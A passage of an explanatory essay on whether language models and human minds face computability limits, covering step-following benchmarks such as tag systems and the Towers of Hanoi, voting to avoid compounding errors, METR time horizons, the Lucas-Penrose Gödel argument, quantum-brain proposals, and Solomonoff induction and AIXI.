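| E | D |

The first symbol is B, so the system adds D and removes B A, which leaves E E C D. The next two strings are C D D and D E E E D D. After 18 steps only one symbol is left and the system stops. A child could follow these rules, yet the class of tag systems that remove two symbols at a time is Turing-complete.

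Each model had to write out the queue after every step of 100 such systems, for up to 30 steps each. The pass rate is the share of systems it completed without a mistake.

| Model | Pass rate | Score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 92.0% |
| Grok 3 | 86% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45% | 79.8% |
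| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 48.1% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 87.3% |

Across 12 leading models, the pass rate correlated strongly (0.88) with the average score on three reasoning benchmarks. But o3-mini, which was not among the 12, did very well at competition mathematics and failed almost completely at following the rules. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than DeepSeek-V3, the standard model it came from. Wu and colleagues generally limited answers to 16,384 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

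A 94% pass rate over 30 steps corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per step. At that rate, a model has an even chance of reaching about 340 steps without an error. This roughly matches what Wu and colleagues found when they let Gemini continue for up to 1,000 steps on ten systems. It failed on all ten, between step 16 and step 683.

Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their strong conclusion that a model which generates text token by token must eventually fail. Llama-4, which was given only two symbols at a time, correctly applied every rule of the universal machine that Lewandowski and colleagues built, whereas Gemini had to keep track of a growing text.

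### The argument over Apple's puzzles

The best-known test of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. One of its four puzzles was the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

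Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four puzzles of increasing size and sampled each model 25 times at each size. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

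Lawsen (2025) raised several objections to Shojaee and colleagues' study in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. The most damaging objection is about River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues scored these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. The results for large River Crossing puzzles therefore provide no evidence about reasoning.

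The Towers of Hanoi always has a solution, so the objection there was about output length. Each move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. But, as Lawsen concedes, most models collapsed before nine disks, which take only about 5,000 tokens. He suggests that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long, and quotes an output that breaks off with a remark to that effect. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a 30,000-token limit, which no model reached. Token limits were probably not the main cause of the collapse.

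Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They almost always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models know the method, or at least a famous program for it, but not that they can carry out 32,767 moves themselves.

Compounding error could explain a good part of the collapse. Take an imaginary model that makes every move with a steady 99% accuracy:

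| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Plotted against the number of disks, this would look like a sudden failure to reason, although the model is exactly as good at each move with nine disks as with five. The calculation doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why some struggled with puzzles that have much shorter solutions but require more planning. In Blocks World, for example, the models were instructed to find the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks, which is computationally hard.

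### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without intermediate reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of making no errors through turn 15.

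The error rate rose as the task went on, so the simple formula was too optimistic. To find out why the rate rose, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the whole history was correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the team put into the history, the lower the accuracy at that turn. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way apparently continues a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this.

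Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected by wrong totals in their history, and removing the history reduced this effect in the other models. Small steps and external bookkeeping also reduced mistakes by agents working on long arithmetic expressions. *LEAD* (2026) describes an extreme version of this approach for the Towers of Hanoi, in which the model sees only the current position and makes one move.

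In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave a model many words at once and asked for the total in a single turn. They looked for the longest list it could total correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly | 6 or fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

The limit on serial depth can't by itself explain the first row, because a constant-depth circuit can add up a list of any length. More likely, those models hadn't learned a reliable way to add up a list in one pass during training.

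These step counts come from models released by August 2025, and the gap between GPT-5 and its competitors shows how quickly such counts become outdated. None of them establishes a limit on the models of late 2026.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) attempted the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning. Each call to the model contained a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, and ordinary code passed both to the next call.

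For each move, the code collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
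| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a mistake about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini made about one mistake in a thousand moves, so a lead of three votes was enough for the system to complete all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

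Voting works this well only on small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. Sinha and colleagues had found that a majority vote over complete answers barely increased the length of the lists a model could add up.

The calculation also assumes that different attempts fail independently. If the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one on some step, more votes make that mistake more likely. In a trial of 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs, which gives the assumption some support. But some moves in the full run were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were often wrong, and that discarding them reduced repeated mistakes on the same move.

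A short conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, so this experiment is useful as a test of error correction. It worked because somebody had already divided the task into steps that the model usually gets right. Any computation can in principle be divided like this, since a Turing machine only applies small rules. But for tasks such as designing an experiment, nobody can write down the steps in advance, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems a system could break up in this way. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using models that also propose ways to divide the task and vote on them.

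### Longer tasks from the same kind of machine

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on more realistic work, mostly in software. It estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

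The most recent values are less certain. A correction to METR's method, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026), lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so these tasks are too short to establish the newest models' limits.

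From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon became about 90 times as long, or at least 70 times with the largest correction. By Sinha and colleagues' simple formula, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.011% would be enough to lengthen the horizon 90-fold. Better knowledge and planning also contributed, and minutes of human work are not equal steps. But none of this progress required moving to a higher computability class. GPT-4 with a Python interpreter was already universal in the same sense as a laptop, and so is every later model with one.

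## Do human minds compute anything a Turing machine cannot?

Nobody has shown that human minds compute anything a Turing machine cannot. The best-known argument relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and it works only if people can be certain that their own mathematical reasoning contains no contradictions, which there is good reason to think they can't. Other arguments start from physics or biology and depend on a process in the brain that no computer could simulate, but nobody has found one.

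### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a computer could check any proof in it. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition and multiplication. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for every consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

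Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of an essay from 1967, sketches the proof:

1. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number. Whether a given proof establishes a given formula then becomes a question about two numbers, which the system can answer by calculation.
2. For any such system F, he constructed a sentence G that means, when decoded, "no number is the number of a proof of G". So G is true if and only if F does not prove it.
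3. Suppose F proved G. The proof would have a number, and F could check it, so F would also prove that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

This reasoning can also be carried out within F, so F can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, and by step 3 it would be inconsistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Feferman, in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, notes that Peano arithmetic is enough to prove that G is equivalent to the consistency of F. Anyone who claims to see that G is true is therefore claiming to know that F is consistent.

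The theorem applies to computers because a Turing machine can list all the theorems of any formal system, and the statements a theorem-proving machine prints are always the theorems of some formal system.

### Lucas's challenge

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought the theorem proved that minds are not machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, presented the argument in its classic form, and Roger Penrose defended versions of it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, gives a compact version, which goes roughly like this:

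1. Suppose a person's mind is equivalent to a Turing machine.
2. Then a Turing machine can list every mathematical statement the person accepts, and these statements and their consequences are the theorems of a formal system F.
3. F is consistent and contains basic arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G.
5. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
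6. So the person accepts a statement that F does not prove, which contradicts premise 2. The mind is not equivalent to that machine, or to any other.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't defeat the argument, because it produces a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas pointed out that even a machine with a rule for adding one Gödel sentence after another without end has a Gödel sentence that isn't on its list. Turing had objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas answered that a mechanist (someone who thinks the mind is a machine) has to name one machine that matches the mind, so it is enough to beat whichever machine the mechanist names. He seems to be right about this, and the argument's problems are in premises 2 and 5.

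Premise 2 does not account for people changing their minds. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. In his review of Penrose's second book, *Shadows of the Mind*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995) points out that a program can also withdraw its earlier answers, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

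A program that can revise its answers can eventually settle on the right one in every case of the halting problem. It first answers "runs for ever" about any program it receives, then runs that program and changes its answer to "stops" if it stops. Nobody can tell in general, though, whether a "runs for ever" is final. Lucas thought his argument also covered machines that adopt axioms provisionally, because they still follow definite rules. But Gödel's method applies only to a machine that lists its theorems without retracting any, and it may be impossible for any program to list, without retractions, the statements that a self-correcting program eventually settles on.

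Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes by their own standards, so only the truths they regard as "unassailable" should count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague. Even when limited to unassailable truths, the argument still depends on premise 5.

### A mind need not know that it is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional too. Putnam made this objection in 1960 and had already raised it with Lucas in conversation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

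For a familiar system such as Peano arithmetic, people know that the Gödel sentence is true, because it follows from the system's consistency. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a principle from outside the system. But a computer with Gentzen's principle among its axioms can prove the same sentence, so this shows only that people are not limited to Peano arithmetic.

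When F contains everything a person could ever prove, the person has no principle outside F left to use. Suppose a mathematician's mind is a Turing machine and is in fact consistent. Its Gödel sentence is then true, but the mathematician cannot establish it, because that would require knowing that all of their own reasoning is consistent. This involves no contradiction, because a mind can be consistent without knowing it. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were secure until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. If the axioms had been consistent, Frege would have been just as confident and would have had no better proof that they were.

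Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes that we correct when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all, since every statement follows from a contradiction. But a person's beliefs might contain a contradiction so obscure that nobody ever derives anything from it. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Perhaps we do, but the assumption could still be false, and a machine could make it too.

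In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everybody else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This doesn't show that other people's minds are of a different kind from his, because he can't assert the sentence only because it is about him. A machine may be unable to assert its Gödel sentence for the same kind of reason.

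### Nobody knows which machine they would be

Benacerraf points out that the theorem prevents a machine only from proving G from its own axioms by its own rules, which Lucas can't do either. Lucas has to argue for G from outside the system, which requires understanding the system well enough to construct G. If the mind is a machine, its program is probably far too complicated for that. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benacerraf concluded that either no formal system contains all of human arithmetical ability, or one does but humans can't understand its description. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They might help him write G down, but he would still need to know that the system was consistent.

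Penrose's first conclusion is that human mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they can know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Putnam accepts this but says that it does not refute mechanism, because our abilities might come from a sound program that we can't recognise as sound. He imagines a program as long as the New York telephone directory, which we could write down without knowing whether it ever prints a false theorem.

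Penrose thought this implausible. He said that any formal system consists of axioms and rules, and that we would surely be able to see that the ones we rely on are valid. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that the program might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". A logician can translate any such program into axioms and rules, but a single rule might then be as complicated as the brain. Language models are a familiar example of such programs, since nobody can tell by reading 32 billion weights whether the model will ever assert a false theorem.

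Feferman criticizes Penrose's argument but shares his conclusion. He finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, and thinks mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration rather than by working through possible proofs one after another. Yet he says Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen his view. He also lists technical errors in Penrose's account of Gödel's theorems, but doubts these errors alone undermine the argument.

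### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which most commentators missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a program and see that it is sound. Chalmers summarises it in steps like these:

1. Suppose I know that my reasoning powers are those of a formal system F.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F" to F, the resulting system, F′, is also sound.
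3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But F′ is just F with the knowledge that I am F, which is exactly what I am. So I both can and cannot prove the sentence.

Strictly, this would show only that I can't know which formal system I am. That would still be remarkable, because neuroscientists could then never discover that a person's reasoning follows a particular program.

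Chalmers thinks the error is in step 2. He shows that a reasoner who is certain of their own consistency runs into a contradiction whether or not their mind is a computer. The proof adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb. Imagine a reasoner who can do basic arithmetic, can draw simple inferences, and knows what they believe. By Gödel's method, one can construct a sentence S that means "I do not believe S". The reasoner can then argue:

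1. If I believed S, I would believe that I believe it.
2. I would also believe what S means, which is that I don't believe it. So my beliefs would contradict each other.
3. I am certain that my beliefs never contradict each other. So I do not believe S.
4. That is what S means, so S is true.

The reasoner now believes S, so by the first two steps their beliefs are contradictory. The proof doesn't assume that the reasoner is a Turing machine, so it also applies to a mind with an oracle for the halting problem, or to an immaterial soul. Penrose blamed a very similar contradiction on the assumption that the mind is a formal system, but this one arises without that assumption. The better conclusion is that nobody can be unassailably certain of their own consistency, though they can have good evidence for it.

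Most of the later literature disagrees with Lucas and Penrose. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) uses general theorems to argue that the arithmetic Lucas attributes to himself is inconsistent. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* (Rucker, 2020) calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse".

### What Gödel himself concluded

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a lecture given to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951 and first published in 1995. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are diophantine problems (problems about equations in whole numbers) that are "absolutely unsolvable", meaning that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle them.

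If the first half is false, some machine produces all the mathematics that humans could ever prove. If that machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but humans could never prove it. Gödel had shown that such sentences can take the form of statements about whole-number equations, so the second half of the disjunction then holds.

Gödel's theorem doesn't determine which half of his disjunction is true, and both might be. Lucas reports that Gödel believed the first half and thought the second false, but that belief needs support from outside the theorem, such as a conviction that human reasoning can answer every clear question people ask. The disjunction itself is also less precise than it looks. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who warned that it is not obvious what it means to say that a mind, or even one person's mind, is a finite machine.

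### Could the brain use physics that no computer can simulate?

The Church–Turing thesis is about mechanical procedures. The physical Church–Turing thesis goes further and holds that a Turing machine, given enough time and tape, can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. If this is true and the mind is a physical process, a Turing machine can simulate the mind. Nobody can prove the physical thesis, but no known process clearly violates it.

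Quantum computers can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. They may be much faster than ordinary computers at some tasks, but an ordinary computer can simulate them slowly. Chance doesn't help much either. A machine that tosses coins can print a sequence that no program would print, but Karel de Leeuw and colleagues proved in 1956 that fair coins do not let a machine reliably compute any function that it couldn't compute without them.

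Penrose therefore needs something more unusual than quantum mechanics or randomness. A quantum system can be in a superposition, or combination of several states, until it collapses into one of them. Penrose proposed that gravity causes the collapse. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. The encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument* explains that, in this theory, the state after a collapse is neither random nor the output of an algorithm. Rucker rightly treats this proposal separately from the Gödel argument, since either could be wrong without the other being wrong. But Chalmers observes that a reader who rejects the Gödel argument has little reason left to think that physics is uncomputable.

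The proposal also has a more practical difficulty. Superpositions survive only while their surroundings leave them undisturbed, and the brain is warm and wet. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 how quickly disturbances would destroy them. In 2002 Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied that he had analysed a different superposition from the one in the theory. They also objected that his formula wrongly makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises. These are the two sets of estimates:

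| Estimate | System | Lifetime of the superposition, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | a neuron both firing and not firing | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| Tegmark | a microtubule | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues | a microtubule, with their corrections | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues | a microtubule shielded by a gel and ordered water | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Tegmark compared his figures with the time that events in neurons take, which is between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Only the last estimate in the table fully reaches that range, and it depends on shielding that Hagan and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

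Two experiments published in 2024 have encouraged the theory's supporters. Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that networks of tryptophan, an amino acid, in microtubules collectively emit ultraviolet light, a quantum effect, at room temperature. Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. The first experiment doesn't show that neurons use the effect, and the drug might have delayed unconsciousness in ways that involve no superpositions.

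Neither experiment tested whether the brain does anything uncomputable, and even much stronger results might not settle that question:

| Suppose that ... | Consequence for computability |
|---|---|
| Anaesthetics work by acting on microtubules | none |
| Superpositions in microtubules last long enough to affect neurons | the brain might be a quantum computer, which a Turing machine can simulate |
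| Gravity collapses superpositions, with a random result | still no new class of solvable problems |
| The result follows an uncomputable rule, and neurons use it | brains might solve problems that no Turing machine can |

Only the last row would prove Penrose right, and it would be very hard to establish by observation. The philosopher David Boyer noted in 1983 that a person's total output is finite, so a machine could contain a copy of it. The results of any series of experiments are also finite, so a machine could contain those too. To be persuaded that a process is uncomputable, scientists would need a well-confirmed theory that implies it, and Penrose has not yet supplied one.

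### Analogue networks and the trouble with noise

Machines that would compute more than a Turing machine are called hypercomputers. The best-known proposal that resembles a brain comes from Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, whose recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine using only fractions as weights. In the 1990s they also proved that these analogue networks, whose values vary continuously, can compute more than a Turing machine if the weights can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits.

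The extra power comes from the digits of the network's weights. Given a list of all programs, the nth binary digit of a weight could be 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it doesn't. A network with this weight could solve the halting problem by reading off the right digit. This is like wiring the answers into a circuit family, except that one number holds them all. An engineer would have to know the answers already to set the weight deliberately.

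Such a number might conceivably occur in nature, but the network would still have to read it. Reading the 100th binary digit of a voltage means measuring it to about one part in 10³⁰, and the random motion of electrons would drown out a signal far larger than that. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that with realistic noise, an analogue network of fixed size can do no more than a finite automaton. Maass and Sontag showed a year later that common kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, weaken it further. It can then reliably recognise only patterns that depend on a fixed number of the most recent symbols, so it can't even solve parity for inputs of every length. Neurons are noisy too, so their being analogue is no reason to think they can compute more than a Turing machine.

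### "Super-Turing" hardware

Siegelmann used "super-Turing" for computation beyond the reach of any Turing machine, but some engineers now use the term differently. In 2025, Jungmin Lee, Yong Chen and colleagues described a "Super-Turing" circuit in *Science Advances*. Its components, called synaptic resistors, process signals and change their own strengths at the same time, so the circuit learns while it works. Without earlier training, it steered a simulated drone around obstacles to a target. The team reported that it learned faster and used much less power than neural networks running on a computer.

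The team contrasted their circuit with computers "based on the Turing model", whose AI algorithms stay fixed during use. Companies usually deploy AI models this way, but a Turing machine can store a network's weights on its tape and change them after every input, and ordinary computers have run programs that learn like this for decades. So the circuit may well be a real advance in speed and energy use, but it doesn't belong to a new computability class.

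### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that general AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a critical review of the book, sets out their argument in eight steps. The core of it is:

1. Only a software emulation of the human brain could give a machine human-level intelligence.
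2. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict complex systems accurately enough.
4. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and superhuman intelligence is too.

Complex systems, in their sense, have properties that make statistical models fail. Averaging over time and space loses information about these systems, and their next step can depend on much more of their history than the last one or two steps. The errors of even an approximate model grow exponentially.

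Rapaport mainly objects that the book doesn't prove the impossibility it asserts. Landgrebe and Smith compare this impossibility to the unsolvability of the halting problem, which has been proved, but mostly support it by saying that current mathematics has no suitable method. They admit that mathematicians will find new kinds of model, then dismiss the necessary revolution in mathematics on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also quotes a textbook on complex systems that they cite, which calls such systems "algorithmic".

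Rapaport also rejects the first step. Researchers want a machine with abilities somewhere in the human range, which doesn't require copying anyone's brain. Self-driving cars need to have fewer serious accidents than people do, not to be provably perfect. Humans get by with incomplete models of the world, and he thinks any thinker has to, because attending to everything would make action impossible. He compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

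Being hard to predict is different from being uncomputable. A computer can simulate turbulent water step by step. A tiny error in the starting conditions will make the simulation diverge from a particular river, but it may still behave like a river. Similarly, a program could hold a sensible conversation without predicting what a particular person would have said.

One of the book's examples has also become weaker since publication. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network that responds appropriately in any conversation. In July 2023, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably already gave such responses, though he denied that it understood them.

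### Are organisms more than algorithms?

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in a 2022 paper that living things do something no algorithm can. They focused on affordances, the opportunities for action that an object offers an organism. A screwdriver can turn screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. They claim that nobody can list all its uses or deduce each new use from the earlier ones. They argue that an algorithm works only within possibilities its programmer defined in advance, while an organism can discover new ones that serve its own goals. They conclude that AI built from algorithms cannot become generally intelligent.

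The argument's weak point is its claim about algorithms, because a fixed set of rules doesn't imply a fixed list of possible results. The cellular automaton Rule 110, for example, has fixed rules but can run any program. People can't list all the uses of a screwdriver either, but they think of one when they need it. To do the same, a program would have to search well, but it wouldn't need a complete list. The argument may work better as a criticism of AI systems that have no goals or needs of their own, which is a separate issue from computability.

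Related claims about organisms have a longer history. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that organisms produce all the components that keep their own processes running, and that a Turing machine can't simulate this circular organisation. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed the circularity in the lambda calculus, a formal language with the same power as a Turing machine, so circularity alone doesn't prevent simulation. They allowed that a fuller definition of life might include something uncomputable, but nobody has yet identified what it would be.

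## Which problems can no program solve, and do they limit general intelligence?

No program can determine in every case whether another program stops, and none can learn to predict every sequence that programs can generate. These limits prevent any computer from being perfectly intelligent by the best-known mathematical definitions. But they don't rule out general intelligence, because doing what people do doesn't require solving every possible problem, and people almost certainly have the same limits.

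### An ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal way to predict the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could have generated the symbols so far and gives shorter programs more weight. If |p| is the length of program p in bits, the total weight behind a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

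The sum excludes programs that only add unused bits to the end of one already counted. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and, for simplicity, only two programs fit it. A 20-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 30-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The first program is 10 bits shorter, so it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second, and the next symbol is 0 with a probability of about 99.9%.

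Whenever the method favours the wrong symbol, at least half of the remaining weight disappears, but the program that generates the sequence keeps its weight. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the method can therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

No program can calculate M(x), because of the halting problem. A program that has printed 01010 after a billion steps might print the next symbol one step later, or it might run for ever without printing anything more. A computer can run all programs for longer and longer to get estimates that rise towards M(x), but it can't determine in general how far below M(x) an estimate still is.

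Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, is uncomputable for a similar reason. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out all the shorter ones, including any that are still running.

### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to AIXI, the agent that plans using every computable model of its environment. At each step the agent chooses an action a, then receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. AIXI chooses its action at step k to maximise the expected total reward up to a final step m:

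aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−|q|

The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that would produce exactly these percepts in response to these actions. The alternating sums and maximums resemble a chess player's planning. The sums average over what might happen after each action, and the maximums select the best action at each step.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

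Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it, so scores do too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the measure.

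No program can calculate this score exactly, because no program can calculate K. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing K with Leonid Levin's measure Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Kt is computable because it counts running time. Once a search has found a program with a total of 40, any program with a lower total must finish within 2⁴⁰ steps, so the search can stop any program that runs longer. Even so, the calculation can take far too long to carry out.

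Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXI-tl, has the same difficulty. It considers only agent programs of up to l bits and gives each one t steps per action. Each program recommends an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXI-tl searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward, then follows the proven program with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXI-tl does at least as well as any program within these limits that has a short enough proof. But each action takes about t · 2ˡ steps. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 letters of text, AIXI-tl takes more than 10³⁰⁰ times as long as a single candidate program.

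### Powerful predictors must be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no simple computable predictor can learn every sequence up to a high complexity. This suggests that a practical general intelligence can't have a design as simple as AIXI's, whose definition fits on one line.

Take a simple predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. It is wrong every time on the sequence 101010..., even though this sequence is very simple. The same trick works against any predictor:

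1. Write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the opposite of its guess.
2. This program needs only a few more bits than the predictor, so the sequence it prints is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
3. Every predictor therefore fails completely on some sequence about as complex as itself, or simpler.
4. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Here, learning a sequence means eventually making no more mistakes.

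Random guesses don't help, because the opposing program can calculate the predictor's probabilities and print the symbol it considers less likely.

Legg also found a predictor that almost matches this limit. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, and its code contains the number of these programs that keep printing forever. Without this number, it couldn't determine how long to run the slower ones. So most of the predictor's length is information about a version of the halting problem.

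Beyond a certain complexity, a formal system can't even prove that a particular program is this powerful, because the proof would also show that the program has a high Kolmogorov complexity. Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, states that every formal system has a limit, and that the system can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above it.

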